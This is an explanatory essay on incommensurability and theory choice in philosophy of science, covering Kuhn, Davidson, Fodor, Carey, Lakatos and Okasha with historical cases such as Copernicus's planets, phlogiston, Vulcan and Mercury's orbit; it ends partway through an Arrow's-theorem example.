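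Students can learn "mass" and "weight" in at least two ways. In the first, a teacher presents f = ma as simply how bodies behave, and the student learns that a body's mass is whatever determines how much a known force accelerates it. The student later learns the law of gravity as a discovery about the attraction between masses. In the second, the teacher starts from gravity, and the student learns that mass is whatever determines how strongly bodies attract each other. The student then learns f = ma later, as a discovery.

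Students who learned in these two ways identify the same masses and accept the same laws, so they will probably never notice a difference. But suppose that observations of the moon's motion repeatedly disagree with the theory. Someone who learned mass through f = ma can consider changing the law of gravity, but a change to f = ma will seem like a misuse of the word "mass". Someone who learned it through gravity will have the opposite reaction. If neither change works and both laws have to be revised, the meaning of "mass" changes for all the students, and the meanings of "force" and "weight" change with it.

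Kuhn simplified on purpose here, and he noted that real students usually learn in several ways at once. A student with several ways of measuring mass can give one up and keep the rest. This weakens the account of which students feel bound to which law, but not the explanation of why these words change as a group.

### "Planet" before and after Copernicus

Kuhn's last account of incommensurability concerns how a lexicon sorts things into kinds. Under his no-overlap principle, two kinds may not share members unless one contains the other. So all dogs can be mammals, but nothing can be both a dog and a cat, or both gold and silver. People need this principle because they expect things of the same kind to behave alike, and something that belonged to two competing kinds would create conflicting expectations.

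This principle is too strong as a rule for all of science. Acetic acid is both an acid and an organic compound, and neither of those kinds contains the other. The principle works better for words that people learn as alternatives, such as "solid", "liquid" and "gas".

Astronomers learned the word "planet" in contrast to "star". Ptolemy used it for the bodies that wander among the fixed stars and circle the earth, while Copernicus used it for the bodies that circle the sun.

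| Body | In Ptolemy's astronomy | In Copernicus's astronomy |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | Planets | Planets |
| Sun | Planet | The body that planets circle (for later Copernicans, a star) |
| Moon | Planet | A body that circles a planet |
| Earth | The centre, not a planet | Planet |

Ptolemy's kind "planet" has seven members and Copernicus's has six. Five bodies belong to both, and neither kind contains the other, so an astronomer cannot simply add Copernicus's kind to Ptolemy's vocabulary. Mars would then be a planet in both senses, and would have to circle both the earth and the sun.

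Ptolemy counted the sun as a planet, so if "planet" is read in his sense, the Copernican statement "Planets circle the sun" implies that the sun circles itself. Kuhn argued that this makes the statement incoherent, which is worse than false, because a Ptolemaic astronomer could at least argue against a false statement. He concluded that nobody could have made the Copernican statement without replacing the old concept of a planet.

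That last step goes too far. A Ptolemaic astronomer could understand "The earth, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn circle the sun" with no new vocabulary, and could deny it. Aristarchus had proposed that the earth circles the sun some four hundred years before Ptolemy. But Copernicans could also apply their new kind, "planet", to bodies that were not on any list. When astronomers found in the 1780s that Uranus was not a star, they called it a planet and knew at once what sort of orbit to look for. So in this case the general statement and the expectations that go with it fail to translate, but the facts about each known body translate without difficulty.

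The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that astronomers can directly compare where the two theories place each planet in the sky, and check both against observation. Feyerabend did not count this case as incommensurable, because a theory of the planets is not a theory of everything.

### Do rival theories talk about the same things?

In 1967 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised what became the standard objection, that two theories can disagree about the world if their words refer to the same things, even if the words differ in sense. A word's sense is the description people associate with it, and its reference is the thing it picks out. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense, but both refer to Venus. If one person claims that the morning star has an atmosphere and another claims that the evening star has none, they contradict each other.

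In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam and other philosophers supported this view with the causal theory of reference. On this theory, someone names a substance in its presence, and later speakers refer to the same substance because they inherited the word, even if all their beliefs about it are wrong. On Putnam's account, "gold" has always referred to the element with atomic number 79, although nobody knew about atomic numbers until the twentieth century. Likewise, he held that "water" already referred to H₂O in 1750.

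Kuhn accepted Putnam's example of gold, apart from some impure samples, but not his example of water. The formula H₂O covers ice and steam, but for chemists in 1750 water had to be liquid, and ice and steam were different substances. Chemists began to treat solid, liquid and gas as states of a single substance only in the 1780s. A modern chemist can say that "water" in 1750 referred to liquid H₂O, but that description uses two properties where Putnam used one, so it is no longer clear that a chemical formula alone determines what people were talking about.

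In *Incommensurability*, Sankey (2006) thinks neither side is entirely right. Scheffler's objection does not cover every case, because a word's reference sometimes changes along with its meaning, as it did for "planet". The causal theory also needs descriptions, since pointing at a sample of water does not settle whether one means liquid, H₂O or drink. But he argues that if descriptions only partly determine reference, the words of two theories are unlikely to refer to entirely different things.

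"Mass" is a harder case than the examples either side prefers. Relativity has two quantities that could be called mass. Rest mass is the m in the formulas above and is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass is m / √(1 − v²/c²) and increases with speed. Newtonians believed both that momentum is mass times velocity, which is exactly true only of relativistic mass, and that mass is the same for every observer, which is true only of rest mass. The philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that there is no fact about which of the two Newton's word referred to. The difference between them was too small to measure at the speeds Newton dealt with.

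In 1978 Philip Kitcher took up a hard case and argued that Priestley's phlogiston terms sometimes referred to real substances, even though phlogiston does not exist. A scientific term, he said, can get its reference in several ways, depending on the occasion. When Priestley described breathing "dephlogisticated air", he was talking about the gas he had just made and inhaled, which was oxygen, but he referred to nothing when he used the term to mean air with its phlogiston removed. A modern chemist can replace each use with a suitable modern expression and find that many of Priestley's reports are true.

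Kuhn agreed in 1983 that modern chemists can often identify what Priestley was referring to in this way, but he argued that this is not translation. The phrases that explain how eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" contain words such as "principle" and "element", which also had meanings that modern chemistry lacks. A principle was a constituent that gave bodies a characteristic property, as phlogiston made them able to burn. People had to learn these words together before they could use any of them.

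Kitcher's procedure also loses Priestley's reasoning. A reader who finds "oxygen" in one of Priestley's sentences and a blank in the next can no longer see why Priestley thought the two were about related things, and so cannot follow his argument. But Kitcher's main purpose is to find out whether Priestley's reports were true. He doesn't need a translation for that, because the referents are enough, and Kuhn conceded those. The philosopher Donald Davidson began a more general dispute about whether the idea of a language that resists translation makes sense at all.

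### Comparing theories without a common language

Kuhn kept revising the idea of incommensurability until he died in 1996. He had finished six of the nine chapters planned for a book, *The Plurality of Worlds*, which was published in 2022 in *The Last Writings of Thomas S. Kuhn*. By the end of his life he thought incommensurability arose between specialities as well as between an old theory and its successor. He compared the history of science to the evolution of species. A discipline splits into specialities whose members no longer fully share a vocabulary, much as two populations that cannot interbreed become separate species. On this view, specialities can develop independently partly because their vocabularies cannot be fully translated into one another.

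The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which covers work up to 2024, treats it as settled that neither Kuhn nor Feyerabend thought incommensurable theories impossible to compare. They denied that anyone can compare them point by point, by writing out the claims of both theories in one neutral language and checking where they conflict. Some claims in one theory have no counterpart in the other. A phlogiston chemist could ask how much phlogiston charcoal contains, but modern chemistry has no rival figure and no way to pose the question. Newton's theory assigns a size to the force of gravity on Mars, while in general relativity no such force acts on the planet.

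Both men also concluded that science does not get closer to the truth, a claim the entry still reports as controversial. Kuhn argued that there is "no shared metric" for saying that a modern physicist's assertions are nearer the truth than Aristotle's. That might be so for whole theories, since no one has a good way to count how much of a theory is true. But it does not follow for particular statements that use none of the few words whose meanings changed. Ptolemy's followers would have understood every word of "The earth goes round the sun", and they were wrong to deny it.

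## Can anyone be confined to one conceptual scheme?

Kuhn thought that no single language could fully express two incommensurable theories. Others have made broader claims about conceptual schemes, the systems of concepts people use to sort and describe the world. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, held that people whose languages differ enough will not form the same picture of the universe from the same physical evidence. If nobody could translate between two schemes, a person who had only one would seem to be confined to it. He could not state what people with the other scheme believed, so he could not find out whether they were right.

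Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that the idea of being confined to one conceptual scheme makes no sense. He noticed that people describe exotic schemes in their own language. Whorf thought that Hopi and English could not be "calibrated", yet he explained in English what Hopi sentences mean. Kuhn described past science in the vocabulary of the science that replaced it.

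### Davidson's argument

1. People with different conceptual schemes speak different languages. Speakers of different languages can still share a scheme, provided that someone can translate one language into the other. A scheme is therefore a set of languages that translate into each other.
2. So two people have different schemes only if nobody can translate between their languages.
3. If we could not translate any significant part of what some creatures did, we would have no reason to call it a language.
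4. If we could translate part of it, we could describe the rest only by relying on what we already understood and agreed about. Nothing would then force us to call the remaining difference a difference in concepts and not a difference of opinion.
5. So we can never be in a position to judge that other people's concepts are radically different from ours.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that there can be no language we are unable to translate. Davidson thought this was true but not obvious, and he refused to establish it by defining a language as something we can translate. He also considered a hypothetical chain of languages, in which we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If they told us so, we would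 wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly.

If being translatable is not what makes something a language, something else must be. Writers on conceptual schemes usually suggest that a language organises or fits the world or experience. Davidson rejected both suggestions. Someone can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but would be baffled if asked to organise the closet itself and leave the shoes and shirts alone. Similarly, a language can organise experience only by picking out separate events, such as losing a button or stubbing a toe, and a language that does this must be very like our own.

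"Fitting" does no better. A theory that fitted all possible evidence, past, present and future, would simply be true. A foreign scheme would then be one that is largely true but that we cannot translate, and Davidson replied that we do not understand truth apart from translation. He relied on a condition that the logician Alfred Tarski set for any theory of truth. For a German sentence, a theory in English has to imply statements such as

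"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The words on the right translate the sentence on the left, so if we could not translate a sentence, we would have nothing to write on the right.

In Davidson's example of partial failure, a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place.) He may have mistaken the boat, but if his eyesight is good and the view is clear, it is more likely that he uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You can work this out only by assuming that he is right about most other things, an assumption Davidson called charity. An interpreter who knows neither what the speakers believe nor what their words mean has to assume that they are mostly right before he can begin.

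If Davidson is right, there is no scheme for a thinker to be confined to. He did not conclude that all of humanity shares one scheme, because that claim makes sense only if it also makes sense to say that schemes differ.

Davidson overstated how hard it is to tell a difference in concepts from a difference of opinion. If your companion calls a ketch a yawl, you can show him a labelled drawing of the two boats and see whether he says he misidentified the boat or changes how he uses the word. Davidson could reply that this answer also needs interpreting, but some interpretations are much simpler than others, and he relied on this himself when he judged which explanation of the remark was more plausible.

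### Truths beyond a nine-year-old

Davidson also draws a conclusion about what could be the case from a premise about what an interpreter could find out. Thomas Nagel objected to this step in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They can talk about a great deal, but they cannot understand Maxwell's equations or general relativity. A philosopher among them who argued as Davidson did would wrongly conclude that his people could express every truth.

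Davidson has a reasonable answer. The nine-year-olds agree with adults about dogs, dinner and the weather, so they can tell that adults are speaking and can even name the subjects they cannot understand. Davidson allowed for such a partial failure of translation against a large background of agreement. But the nine-year-olds still cannot understand general relativity, whether or not this is called a difference of scheme.

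The failure is also one-sided, since adults can translate nearly everything the nine-year-olds say, but the nine-year-olds can translate only some of what adults say. Davidson remarked in passing that he would neglect such asymmetries. These asymmetries matter most for someone who may be missing a concept, because he is on the side that cannot translate.

### Becoming bilingual

Kuhn answered by distinguishing translating a language from learning it. Melogno (2020) describes the distinction, which Kuhn introduced in 1983, as partly a response to objections from Davidson and Putnam. In Kuhn's strict sense, a translator follows a manual that lists which expression can replace which in each context without making a true sentence false. Historians instead look for a way of using the old words that makes sense of the text, and so learn to use them. Kuhn called this interpretation. He held that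 interpreting an out-of-date theory is both possible and essential, while translating it is neither possible nor essential.

Kuhn had this experience with Max Planck's early papers on quantum theory as well as with Aristotle. Planck wrote of an "energy element" hν, which a modern reader takes to be an indivisible quantum of energy. Some passages make no sense on that reading. Kuhn reported that they begin to make sense once one learns that before 1907 Planck meant only a mental division of a continuous range of energy. A physical system could have any energy within the division.

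Kuhn needed only a sentence of ordinary English to explain Planck's old usage, which supports Davidson. Kuhn would reply that such a sentence teaches readers the usage without giving them a modern expression to replace it. The difference between teaching a usage and translating it is slight in Planck's case but greater for the phlogiston chemists, whose terms depend on one another.

Kuhn also thought that a bilingual historian must keep the two vocabularies apart. He compared the old terms to "grue", a word that philosophers invented for a puzzle about prediction. A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Anyone can learn the word, but nobody uses it to predict the colour of the next emerald. The comparison explains why mixing vocabularies causes trouble, but it does not show that translation is impossible,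 since "grue" can be defined using "green" and "blue".

Kuhn and Davidson are closer than their dispute suggests on whether anyone can be confined to one conceptual scheme. Kuhn wrote that a speaker of one language can come to understand anything said in another "with sufficient imagination and effort". He denied only that this ability guarantees a translation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he withdrew his earlier descriptions of the historian's work as a special type of translation.

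Howard Sankey attacked the link between schemes and languages more directly. In *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*, he separated the special vocabulary of a theory from the language in which people discuss it. Priestley and the British chemists who accepted Lavoisier's theory all spoke English, which included both "phlogiston" and "oxygen" even if neither theory's terms could be translated into the other's. On this view a scheme can be a small part of a language, so schemes can differ without whole languages being untranslatable.

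Davidson's best answer is that he never denied differences of this size. He wrote that we can be clear about a breakdown in translation when it is local, because we understand so much around it. He could add that a local difference of vocabulary is unlikely to confine anyone, since the rest of the language can be used to explain it. That seems right, and it is compatible with Sankey's point, because Davidson's argument works against total isolation but not against the view that scientists sometimes lack particular concepts.

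It is also not settled whether every natural language can express what every other can, as the philosopher Jerrold Katz proposed. Linguists have produced a number of counterexamples to this principle. Enos (2022), in *Philosophy and Translatability*, finds that they seriously undermine the principle as Katz worded it, but that the data are often hard to interpret and a slightly weaker version may survive.

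### Fodor's argument against learning new concepts

Kuhn's historian learns concepts from texts whose authors already had them. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that even this kind of learning cannot give anyone a concept they could not already express. He made the argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and again in a debate with the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, published in 1980.

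Suppose an experimenter shows someone some cards and says which of them are "blicks". The learner guesses that a card is a blick if it is green or square, and finds that the guess holds for further cards. He now knows what "blick" means. But he needed the concepts of green, of square and of "or" to make the guess, so he has learned which of his concepts goes with a new word, without gaining a new concept. Fodor thought that all concept learning worked like this, because the only account anyone had proposed was that learners form hypotheses and test them, and a learner can't test a hypothesis he can't state.

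In the debate with Piaget, Fodor applied the argument to logic. Piaget believed that children pass through stages, each with a more powerful system of thought than the last. Suppose someone's only logical words are "and", "or", "not" and "if", which join whole sentences, and he has to learn the word "all". To learn what "All swans are white" means, he has to guess that it is true if every swan is white, but he lacks the concept "every". He can say that this swan is white and that one is white, and so on through all the swans he has met, but he cannot add that there are no others.

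According to Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, this argument led Fodor to hold, at least for a time, that every concept for which people have a single word is innate. That would include "electron", and it is hard to believe that evolution gave hunter-gatherers that concept. But we can't tell from this which premise is false. If learning is only testing hypotheses that the learner can already state, the conclusion is difficult to avoid.

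Jedediah Allen and Mark Bickhard, commenting on Carey's précis, found a gap in Fodor's argument. At some point evolution must have produced minds that represent things out of matter that represented nothing, and it did so without language. Fodor does not explain why learning could not use a similar process. Their objection does not identify the process, but it means that Fodor has not ruled one out.

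### How children learn what "seven" means

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, proposed such a process in her book *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). She named it Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine and the impossible feat of pulling oneself up by one's bootstraps. Carey (2004) explains that the process is possible, but that she kept the word partly because many people have argued that such learning is impossible.

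Her main example is the whole numbers. She argues that infants start with three systems that bear on quantity, and that none of them can represent seven.

| System | What it represents | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking of individual objects | Up to three or four things, with one mental symbol for each | Any symbol for a number |
| Sense of approximate number | Roughly how many things there are | The difference between 10 and 11 |
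| Grammar of quantity | Differences such as "a dog", "dogs", "some" and "all" | Exact numbers above about three |

American middle-class children learn to recite the number words, and to count objects when someone asks "How many?", shortly after they turn two. They take another year and a half to two years to learn that counting gives the number of objects. At first they know what "one" means and treat every other number word as meaning something like "some". Seven to nine months later they work out "two", and then "three" and "four". Carey calls them "subset-knowers" at this stage because they know the meanings of only some of the words they can recite.

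Psychologists have tested such children by asking them to make a set of a given number of things, to estimate how many things a set contains, and to say how many there will be after somebody adds one to a set whose number they have been told. Subset-knowers fail all of these tasks for number words beyond those they know. A child who knows only "one" on one task knows only "one" on the others, and a child who succeeds on one task succeeds on all of them. So the failures do not seem to come from the demands of a particular test.

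On Carey's account, a child gets from reciting to understanding in this way:

1. She memorises the list "one, two, three, four …". It has an order, but the words mean no more to her than "a, b, c, d". Carey calls such symbols placeholders.
2. She connects the word "one" with a mental model of a single object, and applies the word to any set that matches the model one for one. She does the same for "two", "three" and "four", using her ability to track a few objects.
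3. She notices that these four words are also the first four in the list.
4. She sees an analogy between moving one place along the list and adding one object to a set.
5. She concludes that this holds for the rest of the list. If a word stands for n things, the next word stands for n + 1.

After that, the child can use "seven" correctly, although she has no mental model of seven objects to match. Carey's answer to Fodor is that the child first learned a string of words in order, and the words acquired their content later, when she aligned the list with what she knew about small sets. She did not start by stating a hypothesis about seven and then testing it.

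Gopnik (2011) disagrees with Carey and thinks no radical break is needed, because children learn by the same probabilistic principles from the beginning. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, agree with Carey that people can learn concepts that they could not have built from old ones, but argue that bootstrapping is not the only way to do this and is itself more than one process.

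In another commentary on Carey's précis, Lance Rips and Susan Hespos point out that bootstrapping has to start from concepts the child already understands and be something a mind can compute. But if a computation leads from the old concepts to the new ones, they ask, why doesn't the same computation translate between them? Rips and Hespos would give up the claim that the two systems are incommensurable.

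The objection does not quite succeed as it stands. A translation has to preserve what the original said, but a computation need not. When a child who knows four number words concludes that every later word adds one, she goes beyond her evidence, and no rule for rewriting her old beliefs would have given her the new one. (Rips and two other colleagues had argued in 2006 that the evidence doesn't even favour this conclusion, because the first few words fit equally well with numbers that go round in a circle like the hours on a clock.)

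Fodor could also object that the child's conclusion uses the ideas of "next in the list" and "one more". If she could already think in those terms, she had the resources to express the whole numbers all along, just as the card-sorter had the resources for "green or square". Carey replies that the resources were in separate systems, and that some existed only as constraints on how the child's mind worked, not as ideas she could use in a thought. The number words gave her a way to bring them together.

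The experiments do not decide between these descriptions. They show a long delay and then a change across many tasks at once, as Carey predicts. But the tasks use number words, so a follower of Fodor can say that children have the concept and are slow to find the word for it. Carey's argument that they lack the concept depends on her analysis of the three early systems and on there being no fourth. If Carey is right about that, children become able to think something they could not think before.

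### Starting with one scheme and no teacher

Learning to count gives a child more than she had and leaves her old abilities in place. Learning about weight and density is closer to what happened to the chemists of Lavoisier's time, because the child has to give up a concept. According to Carey, many children have a single notion of heaviness that does the work of both weight and density. They are confident that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs 0 grams. The formula

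density = weight / volume

is no help to them at first. To such a child it means that something equals something else divided by something.

A curriculum by Carol Smith gives these placeholders content. Children who say that one grain of rice weighs nothing have to explain why fifty grains weigh something. They use a sensitive balance to weigh a fingerprint. Then they work with drawings of boxes of dots, where the number of boxes stands for volume, the total number of dots for weight, and the number of dots per box for density. Even so, Carey reports that a large proportion of secondary school students never make the change, although their science lessons aim for it.

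These children get their placeholders from adults who already understand them. Scientists who are the first to arrive at a concept have no such help, and Carey says they invent placeholders as tentative ideas worth exploring. Kepler thought the sun somehow moved the planets, and he coined the term *vis motrix* for whatever the sun gave out that moved them. He filled in the details over several years by comparing it with light and magnetism. The term was an ancestor of Newton's gravity, though in Newton's account the sun's gravity changes the planets' velocity rather than keeping them moving.

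Carey finds the same pattern in Darwin, who drew on animal breeding and on Malthus's account of population, and in Maxwell, who borrowed the mathematics of forces in a fluid. All three began with phenomena they could describe in existing terms but not explain. Because these case studies cover only people who succeeded, they don't show how often an invented placeholder leads nowhere. They do show that a person can acquire a new concept without learning it from someone who already has it.

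The four positions have different consequences for someone who starts with a single scheme. On Davidson's view, nothing confines him, and he can come to understand anyone he can talk to. Kuhn agrees that he can come to understand them, but expects he will have to learn their vocabulary as a child or a historian would. Neither view helps him much if he has nobody to talk to and no text to read.

On Fodor's position, a person already has every basic concept he will ever have, even when he is alone, and can only combine them. If a theory needs a concept outside that stock, no teacher can supply it, and if all human beings share the same stock, nobody else can reach the theory either. On Carey's position, he can build a richer scheme by himself. To do so, he needs symbols he can use before he fully understands them, analogies to give them content, and a phenomenon that his existing concepts let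 him describe but not explain.

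## Can rival frameworks be compared by shared reasons?

A scientist who understands two rival theories still has to choose between them. According to Kuhn, each side argues from its own paradigm, and its arguments may persuade outsiders but cannot compel anyone who rejects the paradigm's premises.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that supporters of rival frameworks could appeal to each theory's record of successful predictions. Kuhn himself later pointed to standards that scientists share whatever their paradigm.

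### A hard core and a protective belt

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes Lakatos's method as a radical revision of Popper's way of telling science from non-science. Lakatos disputed Popper's view that one anomaly is enough to reject a theory, arguing that scientists never test a theory on its own.

Lakatos's 1970 paper *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* describes an imaginary astronomer who uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a new planet. When the planet strays from this path, he keeps Newton's laws and proposes that an unseen planet is pulling on it. He applies for money to build a bigger telescope, but the telescope shows nothing. He then suggests that a cloud of dust hides the second planet, and asks for a satellite to look for it. When the satellite finds no cloud, he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed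 its instruments. None of these observations contradicts Newton's laws alone, because each prediction also depends on assumptions about what other objects and forces are present.

Lakatos therefore judged a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. The theories share a "hard core" of assumptions that their supporters have decided not to give up. In Newton's programme these are the three laws of motion and the law of gravity. Around the hard core is a "protective belt" of other assumptions, such as how many planets there are and how the atmosphere bends light. When a prediction fails, scientists change something in the belt instead of blaming the hard core, a rule Lakatos called the negative heuristic. The positive heuristic is the programme's plan for improving the belt.

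Newton's own work shows what such a plan looks like. He first worked out how one planet, treated as a point, would move around a fixed sun. His third law rules out a fixed sun, because the planet must pull back on it, so he let both bodies move around their common centre of gravity. Then he added more planets, treated the bodies as balls instead of points, and allowed for the planets' pull on each other. He did not need an anomaly to decide what to do next. He knew that the early versions were false, so their disagreement with observations did not matter.

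A change to the belt is theoretically progressive if the new version predicts a fact that the old one gave no reason to expect. It is empirically progressive if observers then confirm some of its new predictions. A programme degenerates when its supporters adjust the belt only to fit facts already known. A rival that explains what the old programme explained and also predicts new facts can then replace it.

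### Neptune and Vulcan

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and by the 1830s it had clearly strayed from its calculated path. George Airy, the British Astronomer Royal, suspected that Newton's law of gravity might not hold exactly at so great a distance from the sun. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and added a planet. He worked out where an unseen body would have to be to pull Uranus off course, as John Couch Adams had also done in England, and wrote to the Berlin observatory. Johann Galle received the letter on 23 September 1846 and found Neptune that night, less than one degree from the position Le Verrier had given. (Some of this was luck, because the orbit Le Verrier had calculated for the planet was about a fifth too large.)

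In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point of Mercury's orbit closest to the sun moves slowly round the sun, by about 575 arcseconds a century on modern figures (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532. The remaining 43 would take more than four thousand years to add up to the width of the full moon. Le Verrier, who put the unexplained part at 38 arcseconds, proposed that one or more unseen bodies circled the sun inside Mercury's orbit. Within months a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote that he had seen a small black disc cross the sun that March. Le Verrier questioned him, believed him, and early in 1860 announced the new planet, which astronomers called Vulcan.

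Le Verrier had proposed an unseen planet both times, first to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus and then in that of Mercury. In 1860 Vulcan had better support than Neptune had before Galle looked for it, because the method had recently worked for Uranus and someone had already reported seeing Vulcan. By Lakatos's test, the Vulcan proposal was theoretically progressive, because it predicted that a planet would cross the sun from time to time. Nobody yet knew whether observers would confirm this.

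Astronomers watched for the planet Vulcan in front of the sun but never found it. Two experienced observers reported unknown objects near the sun during the total eclipse of 1878, but their colleagues saw nothing there, and eclipse photographs from the early 1900s showed no such planet. Supporters of Newton's law then proposed matter that would be harder to see. In 1906 the German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger attributed the unexplained part of Mercury's motion to thin clouds of dust around the sun, and chose their density to give the right answer. Newton's programme was now degenerating in its treatment of Mercury, because it fitted a number that was already known and predicted little else.

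In November 1915 Einstein, who had come to general relativity from other problems, used it to calculate how far the closest point should move in each orbit:

Δ = 6πGM / c²a(1 − e²).

Here G is the constant of gravity, M is the sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the long axis of the orbit, and e is a measure of how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury, Δ is about 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury orbits the sun about 415 times a century, which gives 43 arcseconds. Einstein could not adjust any of these numbers to get the right answer, because astronomers and physicists had measured them all independently.

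Lakatos remarked that Mercury's motion had for decades been one of many unsolved difficulties for Newton's theory. It seemed to refute that theory only after Einstein's theory explained it better.

The episode also raises problems for Lakatos, because astronomers did not treat Newton's law as untouchable. Airy had doubted it, and in 1894 the American Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury's motion would fit if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. But that power would also have made the moon's orbit turn over 100 arcseconds more per century than a power of 2 did, and Ernest Brown's work on the moon's motion ruled this out a few years later. Scientists seem to protect some hard-core assumptions more than others, depending on how much else would go wrong if they changed them.

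The other problem is what counts as a new fact, because astronomers had known about Mercury's extra motion for 56 years when Einstein explained it. In 1973 Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed that a fact is new for a theory if the author did not use it in constructing the theory. The merit of a theory then depends partly on its author's biography, and Einstein's case is unclear, since he had dropped an earlier version partly because it gave the wrong figure for Mercury. General relativity also predicted how much the sun bends starlight, which was a new fact on either definition because astronomers first measured it at an eclipse in 1919.

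### How long may a scientist wait?

In his essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), edited by Lakatos and Alan Musgrave, Feyerabend argued that Lakatos's standards can guide scientists only if they set a time limit for abandoning a programme that seems to be degenerating. Without one, scientists could always wait a little longer for the programme to recover, so the standards would never forbid anything. But any particular limit would be arbitrary, and might end a programme just before it recovers.

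Lakatos's own paper describes a recovery that took about a century. In 1815 William Prout, an English physician, proposed that the atomic weights of all elements are whole-number multiples of the weight of hydrogen. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was a stubborn exception, and more careful measurements did not remove it. Around 1920 physicists found that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37, in a ratio of about three to one, and

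(3 × 35 + 37) / 4 = 35.5.

A chemist who gave up Prout's idea in 1860 was not being foolish, and neither was one who kept it.

Lakatos accepted that he had set no time limit, but replied that his method appraises research programmes and does not tell scientists what to do. It allows people to judge in hindsight which of two programmes has done better. A scientist may reasonably keep working on a degenerating programme, so long as he admits its poor record and does not deceive himself about the risk.

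This reply works for verdicts on the past. In 1920 a physicist who preferred Newton's theory could agree with a supporter of Einstein's about which theory had predicted the bending of starlight, because both would use the same words to report where a star appeared on a photograph. But Lakatos also wrote that journals should refuse papers from people who stick to a degenerating programme, and that foundations should refuse them money. This tells editors and funders what to do, so Feyerabend's objection applies to it in full. An editor in 1860 was no better able than Le Verrier to tell that the Vulcan hypothesis would fail where the Neptune hypothesis had succeeded.

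The record also does not settle how to weigh a theory's successful predictions against its other strengths and weaknesses. Kuhn thought scientists could reasonably disagree about this.

### Kuhn's five criteria

Lakatos had accused Kuhn of reducing theory choice to mob psychology. Kuhn answered his critics in a 1977 essay, *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. He said that he had always thought scientists choose theories for good reasons, and named five qualities of a good theory, though he did not claim that the list was complete:

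- Accuracy: its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency: it contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories about related matters.
- Scope: it explains much more than the facts it was designed to explain.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it leads to new phenomena, or to unnoticed relations between known ones.

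These criteria often conflict, and scientists can disagree about how to apply any one of them. Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. If accuracy had been the only criterion, Kepler would have had no reason to take up Copernicus's system. Consistency clearly favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the time explained falling stones and water pumps by assuming that the earth stood still at the centre of the universe.

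Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's in only one sense. To explain the general pattern of a planet's motion, including why it sometimes appears to go backwards, Copernicus needed one circle for each planet and Ptolemy needed two. But calculating where a planet would be on a given night, which was an astronomer's job, took about as much work in either system.

Accuracy can also favor each of two rival theories in different respects. Lavoisier's oxygen theory explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the phlogiston theory had hardly attempted. But the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do, and Lavoisier's theory did not. The criteria did not determine which of these facts mattered more, so chemists had to judge for themselves.

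Kuhn concluded that the criteria work as values that influence a choice, not as rules that determine it. He compared them to proverbs such as "Look before you leap" and "He who hesitates is lost", which give opposite advice but together give a person a better idea of what to consider. Two scientists who accept the same criteria and evidence can therefore rationally choose different theories. Kuhn thought this variation was useful to science.

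Kuhn wrote in 1962 that some scientists, such as Priestley, were unreasonable to resist a new theory for so long, but that a historian will never find the point at which such resistance becomes "illogical or unscientific". Lakatos took a similar position when he refused to set a time limit on such resistance, so the two disagreed less about individual scientists than their quarrel suggests.

The philosopher John Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, objects to the word "values" because people choose their values freely, and two people can hold opposite values without either being mistaken. When two people disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong. This matters for Kuhn's argument because some disagreements about the criteria may be about facts. A scientist who trusts simple theories in some field may be assuming that few causes operate there, and evidence could show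 that he is wrong. But whether it is more important to explain facts about weights or the likeness of metals does not seem to be a factual question.

### Three theories and three criteria

Kuhn said that there is no neutral algorithm (a fixed procedure that takes in the facts and gives an answer) for choosing a theory. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that this could mean either that there are many acceptable algorithms and no good way to choose between them, as Kuhn meant, or that there are none, which is the possibility Okasha examined.

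Okasha used the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about combining many people's preferences into one ranking. He treated each criterion as a voter and each theory as a candidate. He admitted that this may sound odd, but the theorem only requires each voter to rank the candidates.

Suppose that three criteria rank theories A, B and C like this:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
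| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

A scientist might compare theories in pairs and prefer whichever does better on most of the criteria. He could then prefer theory A to theory B because A is more accurate and has greater scope, and B to theory C because B is more accurate and simpler. But he would also prefer C to A because C is simpler and has greater scope, so his preferences would form a cycle and he would have no best theory.

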